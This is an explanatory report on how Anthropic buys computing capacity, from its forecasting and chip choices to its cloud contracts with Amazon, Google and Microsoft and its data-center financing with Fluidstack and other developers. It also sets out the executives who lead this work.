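# Anthropic's computing deals and the people who lead them

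## Who runs Anthropic's computing purchases, and how a purchase works

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that develops the Claude language models. Training a model (producing it from data) and inference (running it to answer users) both require compute, meaning specialised chips and the power and buildings they need. Anthropic rents most of its compute. Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also own stakes in Anthropic, pay to use its models and compete with it. Anthropic calls this arrangement "multifaceted and complex", as quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

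That passage comes from Anthropic's prospectus (Form S-1), which became public on 26 October 2026. A company files this document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. In an amendment of 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion.

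### From forecast to working chips

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, explained how the company buys compute in *Krishna Rao* (2026), a May 2026 interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best. According to Sozai's transcript, *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, he said, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." If the company buys too little, he said, it can't serve its customers and its models fall behind.

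A purchase starts with a forecast. Anthropic models customer demand from the bottom up, adds the compute it needs to keep its models at the frontier, and lays out scenarios for the next one to two years. Rao calls the spread between those scenarios the "cone of uncertainty". It is wide because growth compounds. For example, a business that grows 10 percent a month is about ten times larger after two years, and one that grows 15 percent a month is about 29 times larger. A buyer who planned for 10 percent and grew 15 percent would have about a third of the chips it needed. Anthropic's own growth has been at least that hard to predict. Its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Rao said the company aims for the upper part of the cone, and that updating the forecast once a quarter would be too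 slow.

Anthropic then chooses a type of chip. It uses GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia and AMD sell; Trainium, Amazon's own chip, which it offers through its cloud business, AWS; and TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), which Google developed with Broadcom. The compute team leads the assessment, looking at each offer's price, duration and location, when the chips will arrive, and how efficiently Anthropic could run its own work on them. Rao says the same process covers both stopgap rentals and deals that last for years.

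Anthropic then signs the contract, which for each of the three clouds includes a minimum amount it must pay over the term even if it uses less capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that these minimums total at least $276.2 billion, though Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

Someone also has to pay for chips and buildings before they earn anything. In a cloud contract, that is mostly the cloud company. When developers build data centers for Anthropic, lenders help finance them, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt linked to Anthropic's buildout. Rao said Anthropic itself had raised $75 billion since he joined, with another $50 billion to come from Amazon and Google. He attributed the fundraising more to the cone of uncertainty than to losses.

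After that, everyone waits for construction. Data center size is usually measured in gigawatts (billions of watts) because power limits how many chips can run, and a gigawatt of capacity isn't available at short notice. In April 2026 Anthropic signed a deal with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts of TPUs, with deliveries starting in 2027.

When Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in early 2026, the company brought in little new compute, because a decision made perhaps twelve months earlier had fixed how much would arrive. Its compute bill therefore grew more slowly than its sales. Zinner (2026) calculates from the prospectus, in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, that compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of it a year later. If sales disappointed, that share would rise, because the bills would keep coming.

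A buyer that has ordered too little compute can still get more at short notice, but at a higher price. Rao said that Anthropic looks for near-term compute "wherever we can get it", and gave as an example its deal for SpaceX's Colossus site in Memphis, announced the day he spoke. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that short-term compute cost $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. The loss shows the scale of Anthropic's late buying, but it isn't a clean measure of what under-ordering cost, because those chips presumably also brought in revenue.

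Because of the lag, one deal can have three quite different sizes: what the parties announced, what the contract requires, and what is running. Rao described the Amazon agreement of April 2026, for example, as "up to" five gigawatts and more than $100 billion. The gigawatt figure is a maximum, while the amended prospectus lists a minimum of $110.0 billion payable to Amazon. Neither figure shows how many Trainium chips were running on a given day, although Rao said that much of the capacity was already arriving.

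Some of the "contracted" total was not firmly committed. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion on 2 November, before the total was amended on 10 November. About $213.8 billion of that, nearly a quarter, belonged to arrangements that a party could still terminate or that depended on conditions before they began, according to AdValorem's investor note *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026).

Anthropic's past spending on compute is probably the best public proxy for how much capacity it has running. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, about one percent of the obligations the company reported in November. In the twelve months after 30 September 2026, $70.7 billion falls due, about four times the first-half rate.

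Once the chips work, Anthropic has to divide them among model development, employees who use Claude internally, and customers. It has held daily meetings to do this. Model development gets a guaranteed minimum, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Anthropic also deliberately sets aside compute for its employees. Rao estimated that this compute could instead serve billions of dollars of revenue, but he justified the choice by pointing out that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, writes more than 90 percent of its code. The accounts are consistent with these priorities. By Downing's reading, most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

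### Who does what

Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic after leading research at OpenAI, is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and *Amendment No. 3*, filed on 17 November 2026, give both titles on their covers. After the share sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters, though an independent trust will generally elect a majority of the directors. "Strategic business partners" mostly hold a class of stock without votes. That description fits Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and if they do hold that class, owning part of Anthropic gives them little formal say over whose chips it buys. The clearest evidence of Amodei's own part in the purchases is indirect. Rao said that Amodei has consistently predicted revenue better than Rao himself has,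 and the revenue forecast largely determines the size of an order.

Rao joined in May 2024. Anthropic (2024) described him as a finance executive with nearly twenty years of experience, most recently as chief financial officer of Fanatics Commerce. Before that he was finance chief of Cedar, a healthcare payments company, worked at Airbnb, where he helped raise more than $10 billion, and invested in private equity at Blackstone. The announcement mentioned financial strategy and operations but not compute. Two years later, he was spending 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute. Rao recalls, at his own expense, that in the early days he asked in what year Anthropic planned to reach $1 billion of run-rate revenue, when it had about $250 million.

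Tom Brown, another co-founder, is the chief compute officer, according to Rao in the interview. Brown was an engineer who began teaching himself AI in 2014, after friends suggested that machines might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes. He later worked at OpenAI, where he was lead author of the GPT-3 paper. IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026), whose headline mistakenly calls Brown the CEO, reports the story as he told it in a public conversation with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In early 2024, before Rao had started at Anthropic, Brown took him on a two-and-a-half-hour walk around San Francisco and described the scale of computing infrastructure he expected. Rao thought it sounded crazy, but he now says that much of it has happened.

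James Bradbury has a smaller public profile. Google quoted him as Anthropic's head of compute when it launched its Ironwood TPU in November 2025. He previously worked at Google, where he helped create JAX, a software library that researchers use to program TPUs and other chips. It is not clear from their titles how he and Brown divide the work.

Rahul Patil became chief technology officer in October 2025. He had held the same post at Stripe, the payments company, and before that held senior engineering jobs at AWS, Microsoft and Oracle's cloud business, so he has worked for two of Anthropic's main suppliers. Anthropic put him in charge of all engineering, including compute, infrastructure and inference. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder he replaced, became chief architect and continued to lead pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, which makes him one of the biggest users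 at Anthropic of the computing that the others buy.

Eric Boyd has been head of infrastructure since April 2026. He spent more than a decade at Microsoft as president of its Azure AI Platform. Patil announced the hire on LinkedIn and said Boyd would build and scale infrastructure for both research and products, according to Fierce Network's *Anthropic snags Microsoft exec as new infrastructure chief*. The announcement suggests that Boyd reports to Patil but doesn't confirm it.

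Below this level, Anthropic has been hiring people who know how to get data centers built. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Meta's former leader of data-center construction, and *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Google's head of data-center design followed in October. Tom Blomfield, who joined the compute team in July, has a different background, having co-founded the British bank Monzo (Constantin, 2026, *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic*). Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to arrange data centers through partners instead of buying only cloud services, helps explain these hires.

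It is less clear who negotiated the large contracts, and crediting any one person with a particular deal would be guesswork. Rao says "we" when he describes the Google and Amazon deals and names no negotiator. The appointment notices describe overlapping responsibilities. Patil oversees compute, Brown is chief compute officer, and Rao spends at least a third of his week on it. The safest reading is that the compute team judges the offers, the finance team works out what the company can afford, and the co-founders set the overall goals.

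### Several kinds of chip, and perhaps one more

Most AI developers started out on Nvidia's GPUs. Rao recalled that outsiders thought Anthropic was crazy when it began using Google's TPUs at scale, around the chips' third generation. In May 2026 he described Anthropic as the only language-model lab using all three of Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The prospectus also lists AMD's GPUs.

Chips of different makes do not run the same program. Each needs its own compiler, the software that translates a model's mathematics into instructions for the hardware, and each handles memory and networking differently. Anthropic writes compilers of its own. It also has what the prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software above the compilers that assigns each job to a suitable chip in one cloud or another. Forlini likens it to an intelligent router. The same chip can be used to answer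 customers in the morning and to develop models in the evening. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, is inference, the same kind of computing used to answer customers.

Anthropic can save money by running its fastest models on the newest chips and giving older chips the jobs they still do cheaply. It can also take capacity that a GPU-only rival would have to refuse. Rao, the company's finance chief, believes Anthropic uses compute more efficiently than any other frontier lab. When the interviewer asked how he measured efficiency, he compared successive versions of Claude Opus, each of which processes text more efficiently than the last, but gave no figure for a competitor.

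Having several suppliers also gives Anthropic bargaining power, which is valuable because those suppliers are also its competitors. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn things about its business that help them compete. Rao cited the suppliers' own need for compute as one reason for having several. If Google raises its prices, a customer that can move work from TPUs to Trainium has more leverage than one whose software runs only on TPUs. But Anthropic owes the minimum payments even if it moves its work, so it has the most leverage before it signs a contract.

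The chips are also less interchangeable than Rao's frequent use of the word "fungible" implies. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that developers shape models around particular hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek fitted its model to Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on TPUs. OpenAI's models are sparser than Anthropic's, meaning that a smaller part of the network processes each piece of text, so different chips suit the two companies. If Patel is right, Anthropic can move its work between platforms but loses some performance whenever the fit is poor. Rao partly concedes this when he says that the company wants to use each chip for what it does best.

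Using a mix of chips takes substantial engineering work. The prospectus refers to "years of significant investment", but Anthropic has not publicly said how much it has spent. Rao said the company could now put a sudden delivery of mixed chips to work very quickly, but would have struggled to absorb one even a year or two earlier. As part of this work, Anthropic's engineers work closely with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs Trainium, and influence the design of later versions.

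The next step would be for Anthropic to design its own chip, and in August 2026 it hired Amir Salek, who built Google's TPU program. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026) described the hire as part of a wider move into hardware, while Anthropic said that Salek was joining its compute team. An in-house chip could fit Claude's needs more closely than chips that suppliers design for many customers, and it would give Anthropic another alternative to mention in negotiations. But the compilers and the orchestration layer would have to support one more platform. New processors take years to go from design to large-scale production, so the capacity Anthropic has ordered for 2027 will run on other companies' chips.

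## Renting chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic depends most heavily on Amazon. When it announced a very large order of Google chips in April 2026, it still described Amazon as its "primary cloud provider and training partner" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Amazon and Project Rainier

Amazon and Anthropic's best-known joint project is Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips that AWS announced in December 2024 and switched on in October 2025. Its main campus is in New Carlisle, Indiana.

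A frontier model is too large for one chip, so engineers split the training work across many thousands of them. The chips must constantly exchange results, and they sit idle while they wait. Servers in an ordinary data center exchange data through external network switches, which adds delay. Amazon reduces this delay with the UltraServer, which joins four servers of 16 Trainium2 chips each. A fast direct connection, NeuronLink, lets those 64 chips work as a single unit, according to Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic*. A slower network, Elastic Fabric Adapter, links the UltraServers, including those in different buildings. A cluster of 500,000 chips has about 7,800 UltraServers.

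AWS had nearly 500,000 chips in place when it switched Rainier on, and Anthropic said this was more than five times the compute it had used for earlier Claude models. SiliconANGLE (2025) placed all of the chips in seven buildings on one campus, but Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* described them as spread across several US data centers. AWS expected Anthropic to be using more than one million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025.

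When Anthropic announced a larger Amazon deal in April 2026, it wrote that it was using "over one million Trainium2 chips" to train and serve Claude. It had therefore met the target by April, but may not have done so by December 2025. The number covers all the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic uses, wherever they are.

The best evidence on New Carlisle is an outside estimate, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, updated in October 2026. It put the site's computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts, with computing power equal to about 818,000 H100s, an older Nvidia GPU that analysts use as a unit. A Trainium2 chip is slower than an H100, so the site would hold more than 818,000 Trainium2s. Epoch used satellite images, regulatory filings and press reports, which are good evidence of what Amazon has built but much weaker evidence of how much Anthropic uses on a given day. Epoch expects the site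 to reach 1,925 megawatts in early 2028, and Amazon reportedly plans 23 more buildings there.

The April 2026 deal covers much more than New Carlisle. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS for up to five gigawatts of new capacity. The order includes Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, with an option on later generations. Nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity was due by the end of 2026. The prospectus lists the commitment as at least $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036.

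That minimum probably wouldn't pay for five gigawatts. Epoch estimates that the first gigawatt at New Carlisle cost $39.3 billion to build and equip. At that price, five gigawatts would cost nearly $200 billion, excluding electricity. This is a rough check because newer chips will have different costs, but it suggests that Anthropic will either spend well above the minimum or receive well under five gigawatts.

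Amazon's investment grew along with the contract. Amazon had invested $8 billion before April 2026, then put in another $5 billion and announced up to $20 billion more. Zinner found that the first version of the prospectus listed up to $15 billion of further financing, not $20 billion. Amazon releases this money $5 billion at a time as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity under their commercial agreements. The most likely explanation for the lower figure is that Amazon has already paid one $5 billion installment. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's total investment at about $18 billion, which is the original $8 billion plus two payments of $5 billion. Outsiders can't tell how close the next installment is, because Anthropic blacked out the capacity thresholds in the contracts it filed, according to *Anthropic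 IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Some of Amazon's money is still formally a loan. Amazon holds interest-free convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, but $6.2 billion of them could not convert because its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12 percent. The right to convert makes the notes worth far more than Amazon lent. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. If any notes remain at maturity, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

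Some notes converted when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, after which Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the outstanding stock. That is above the 12 percent cap, so the cap presumably also counts shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. If Amazon waived the cap and converted everything, it would own 23.6 percent.

### Google and its TPUs

Anthropic announced its first very large TPU order in October 2025. The order was reportedly for up to one million chips and more than a gigawatt of capacity, which Anthropic expected to come online during 2026 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The next order was an April 2026 deal with Google and Broadcom, which Anthropic first announced as "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs. Rao called it the company's largest compute commitment up to then. A funding release published in May by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign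 wealth fund, gave the size as five gigawatts. Most of the new capacity will be in the United States. Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic under separate terms.

In its first prospectus, Anthropic reported a minimum of about $114.5 billion payable to Google. A week later, the amendment of 2 November put the figure at $121.3 billion, for the period from April 2026 to July 2033. The two companies had signed the underlying hosting agreement in March and kept amending it through October, as Sean notes, so a late change to the contract may explain the extra $6.8 billion. Before the filing, the press had reported a Google commitment of $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not establish whether that covered the same agreements, so the smaller figure in the filing is not necessarily a correction.

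Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The final cost depends on prices, how much capacity is delivered and whether the parties meet certain conditions for deploying it. Anthropic therefore left the estimate out of its table of contractual obligations, and the $895.4 billion total in the November amendment doesn't include it. Google is only one of the providers of that capacity, so it wouldn't receive all of the money.

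The number of TPUs running is harder to determine than the number of Trainium chips, because Anthropic gave a count for Trainium2 in its April announcements but none for TPUs. The October 2025 figures were for the maximum number of chips and the planned power capacity, and the five gigawatts ordered in April don't start arriving until 2027.

The figures for Google's investment look inconsistent at first. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). But in its October prospectus, Anthropic described Google buying about $10 billion in shares and providing up to $20 billion in further financing, for a total of up to about $30 billion.

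A payment between the two dates would explain the difference. The contract that Anthropic filed as an exhibit still allowed Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so the $20 billion looks like what remained of a larger sum. Lichtenberg's total supports this. He calculates that Google had invested about $23 billion before the share sale, roughly $3 billion of it by 2025. That leaves $20 billion for 2026, twice the initial purchase. In November, Google bought another $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), that purchase reduced the remaining financing from $20 billion to $10 billion. On this reading, Google has paid $30 billion of its $40 billion, and the last $10 billion is still conditional.

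Anthropic can ask for that money until December 2030. It must first meet conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and reach targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets before. If Anthropic missed a target, Google could defer the funding tied to that target, so the money would be hardest to get when weak sales made Anthropic need it most.

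Google owned 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the share sale. Its agreement caps the stake at 14.99 percent, and any financing that would take Google over the cap remains an interest-free note.

### Microsoft and Nvidia

Anthropic added Microsoft as a major supplier in November 2025, in a joint agreement with Nvidia. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia chips. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

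The prospectus gives a minimum of $44.9 billion, half as much again as the announced figure, presumably because Anthropic ordered more capacity after the announcement. Anthropic first gave the end date as May 2033 and then, in the November amendment, as June 2033. The minimum applies only from November 2026, a year after the parties signed, so there has been little time to get capacity working under this contract. Microsoft also told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. It is unclear whether any of that capacity was meant for Anthropic.

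Anthropic mostly gets access to Nvidia's GPUs through cloud companies. Rijo lists Nvidia as an indirect supplier whose chips underlie capacity deals worth up to about $206 billion. Nvidia therefore benefits when Anthropic rents GPUs, whichever cloud company it rents them from.

Both companies bought more Anthropic stock in November 2026, when Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of nonvoting shares to seven technology companies at $83 a share, the same price the public paid (Anthropic, 2026). Google bought about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Microsoft, Nvidia, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the remaining shares, worth roughly $12.5 billion.

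### When Anthropic can leave

The table gives the minimums from the November amendment. Sean calculated the yearly averages, and Cape Fear Advisors compared them with each supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | 4.1% (Alphabet) |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | 1.5% |
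| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | 2.1% |

The averages add up to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, so it could meet these three minimums without increasing its total spending if enough of it went to the suppliers in these deals. The actual payments will vary from year to year because they depend on when each block of capacity arrives.

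Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay any shortfall from the minimum, in a payment called a "true-up". If Anthropic had bought $95 billion of services from Amazon by the time the contract ended, it would owe another $15 billion for computing it never used, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It has no general right to leave if demand falls or another company sells a better chip. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts this with Anthropic's own customers, who can leave at any time.

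The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, so if Microsoft runs late, Anthropic can look elsewhere for that portion. To cancel over a delay by Amazon or Google, Anthropic would have to show that the delay was a serious breach or rely on one of the exceptions. All three suppliers have a strong reason to deliver, because they are paid only when they hand over the capacity.

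### Suppliers that are also competitors

Google and Amazon sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. In the prospectus, Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

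The most direct danger is that a supplier short of chips will meet its own needs first. Anthropic warns that the cloud providers may also favor other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

The cloud companies also sell Claude. Their marketplaces accounted for about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, and they keep a fee on each sale. According to Anthropic, this gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". Amazon can see what a customer pays for Claude while trying to sell the same customer Nova. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such investments when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

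Several things limit what the suppliers can do, most clearly their lack of votes. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic, all in nonvoting Class N stock, and Microsoft and Nvidia bought the same class in November. If a supplier sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become voting shares, but the founders would keep their 50.1 percent of the general vote.

The ownership caps are weaker protection than they look, because each investor can waive its own. Amazon chose not to waive its cap for the share sale, but it could still do so later.

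The suppliers' investments in Anthropic are probably a better safeguard. At the offering price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, each more than the minimum Anthropic owes that company for computing. A supplier that withheld chips from Anthropic would damage its own investment, and if it broke the contract badly enough, it could also lose the remaining payments. This safeguard is weaker for Google, which has more to lose than Amazon if Claude takes customers from Gemini. Either company could also give its own researchers the first batch of a new chip without breaking a contract.

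Suppliers also have influence that doesn't depend on votes. Amazon's remaining financing is tied to capacity milestones in its contracts with Anthropic, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding on AWS even if another cloud makes a better offer. Google can defer some of its money if revenue falls short. Zinner points out that having these rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

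Nonvoting stock also has the drawback of reducing what Anthropic must disclose. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the sections of a prospectus on principal shareholders and related parties cover holders of voting securities. They therefore leave out Anthropic's largest investors, which are also its largest suppliers. The filing still describes the supply contracts elsewhere, but with the prices, revenue targets and capacity thresholds blacked out.

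Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* suggested in April that relying on competitors might eventually force Anthropic to spend more on compute of its own. Anthropic had already announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025 to build data centers in the United States.

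## Building data centers with Fluidstack and other developers

The November 2025 plan was for data centers in Texas and New York, with more sites to follow. Anthropic (2025) expected them to open throughout 2026 and to create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. The project was the first big build-out that Anthropic took on directly instead of through a cloud company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025).

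Its partner, Fluidstack, is a British startup that develops and operates data centers for AI companies. Co-founder Gary Wu is its chief executive. Anthropic said it chose Fluidstack for its "exceptional agility" and its ability to deliver gigawatts of power quickly. Fluidstack was small for a project of this size. When it raised $830 million in July 2026, investors valued it at $7.5 billion, less than a sixth of the plan's cost, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026). That helps explain why lenders wanted a larger company to back its commitments.

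### The five sites

Anthropic named two states but gave no addresses. People familiar with the financing disclosed the locations of five sites in June 2026, according to iFeng's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026). Epoch AI lists the same five sites with their debts and their IT power, the power available to the computers.

| Site | Location | Developer | IT power | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
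| Lake Mariner | Near Buffalo, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Colorado City, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | St. Francisville, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Sullivan County, Indiana | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |
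| Total | | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion |

TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 started by mining bitcoin, which uses a lot of electricity, so they already had sites with large power connections. iFeng names TeraWulf as the developer at Abernathy too. TeraWulf left a joint venture with Fluidstack in July, which probably explains why Epoch's August list doesn't mention TeraWulf at Abernathy.

At each site, the buildings belong to a company that the developer created for that project, not to Anthropic. Epoch's account doesn't establish whether each developer owns or leases the land.

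Only one building is known to have opened. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, updated in August 2026, dates the first building's opening there to May and puts its IT power at 42 megawatts, about 3 percent of the five-site total. Epoch expected a second building by the end of October, which would have brought the site to 210 megawatts, and a third by the end of March 2027, about three months later than TeraWulf's target. The amount of capacity running in December 2026 isn't public. Even if the second building opened on time and another site opened unnoticed, most of the capacity probably missed the original date.

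### How a site comes together

The developer supplies permits, a construction team and a site with a large power connection, all of which are scarce. Its project company acts as landlord, signing a long lease with Fluidstack and borrowing most of the construction money against the expected rent. Once a building is ready, Fluidstack starts paying rent, which the project company uses to repay the lenders. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running it.

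Lenders have to believe that Fluidstack will keep paying for years. Google therefore provides a backstop, a promise to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack defaults. At Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

The Lake Mariner lease runs for ten years, with two options to extend it by five years each. The lenders charge 7.75 percent, or about $248 million a year on the full $3.2 billion, which is a fairly high rate for debt that Google backs. Epoch suggests that lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise, which takes effect only when each lease begins. Until then, they rely on TeraWulf, which has committed to fund the rest of the construction.

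A separate lease covers the chips, which have a different owner and different lenders. They also cost much more than the buildings. Epoch estimates that Lake Mariner will have cost $14.3 billion once its three buildings are full of TPUs, more than four times the project's debt.

### If Anthropic stopped paying: the Hubbard campus

A campus in Hubbard, Texas, about 70 miles south of Dallas, is a good case for tracing who would lose money. Nexus Data Centers is the developer, and Anthropic signed the leases itself. The campus is separate from the five Fluidstack sites.

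The financing package is worth roughly $16 billion, according to Dina's *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (2026). Most of it is senior debt, which Nexus must repay first. In July the plan was a $15 billion loan from a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley, according to Yicai's *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026). The investment firm Eagle Point is the largest investor in the remaining $1.3 billion, a "HoldCo" loan. The borrower in a HoldCo loan is a holding company that owns the project, so its lenders are repaid only from what is left after the project has paid the banks, and they normally charge more for that risk.

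Google's guarantee covers Anthropic's payments under four leases and under a contract for electricity from the campus's own gas plant of up to 1.6 gigawatts. The guarantee is limited, and one of Yicai's sources said Google offered only the minimum that the banks needed to go ahead. The parties were still negotiating when Yicai reported this, so the final terms may differ.

If Anthropic stopped paying after the campus opened, Google would cover the rent and power bill up to its limit while Nexus looked for another tenant. If the guarantee ran out before Nexus found one at a similar rent, Nexus's owners would lose their money first, followed by Eagle Point and the other HoldCo lenders. The banks would lose money only if the campus was then worth less than the senior debt. Google's limit isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how likely these losses are.

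Google also owns Anthropic shares and supplies the chips for Hubbard, so it would have to pay on the guarantee just as its investment lost value and it lost a large customer.

If Nexus never finished the campus, Nexus and its lenders would bear the cost of the failed project, assuming that Google's promise starts with the leases, as it does at Lake Mariner. Anthropic would owe little or no rent but would lack computing capacity it had planned on.

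### From one plan to Anthropic Direct

Hubbard fits the approach Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, then build and run the data center, while Anthropic leases the chips inside it. Anthropic said in its prospectus that the first such facility opened in 2026. It didn't name the site, but Lake Mariner is the obvious candidate. Fluidstack still provides development and operations services.

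Anthropic commits to the building first and the chips later. Its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), describes the aim as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). This makes sense because chips improve quickly and a powered building is harder to get at short notice. As a result, very little of the build-out shows up as Anthropic's own capital spending. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

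Anthropic's clearest change from the original plan came in July 2026, when it leased a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, directly from TeraWulf. At Lake Mariner, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, which pays TeraWulf. The Hawesville lease is worth $19 billion over 20 years for up to 401 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). That averages $950 million a year, or about $2.4 million per megawatt per year, and the chips presumably cost extra. The first phase should open in the second half of 2027, and Cape Fear Advisors found in TeraWulf's filing that deliveries continue into 2028.

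In August, Anthropic arranged funding for a group of sites at once. GIC and the Australian financial group Macquarie will pay for and own new US data centers, and Anthropic will rent them, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026).

Then in November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had bought some equipment itself. It took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar gas generators from OnePWR, a San Antonio company, in a $3.4 billion deal (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). This presumably gets Anthropic its generators sooner than placing new orders would.

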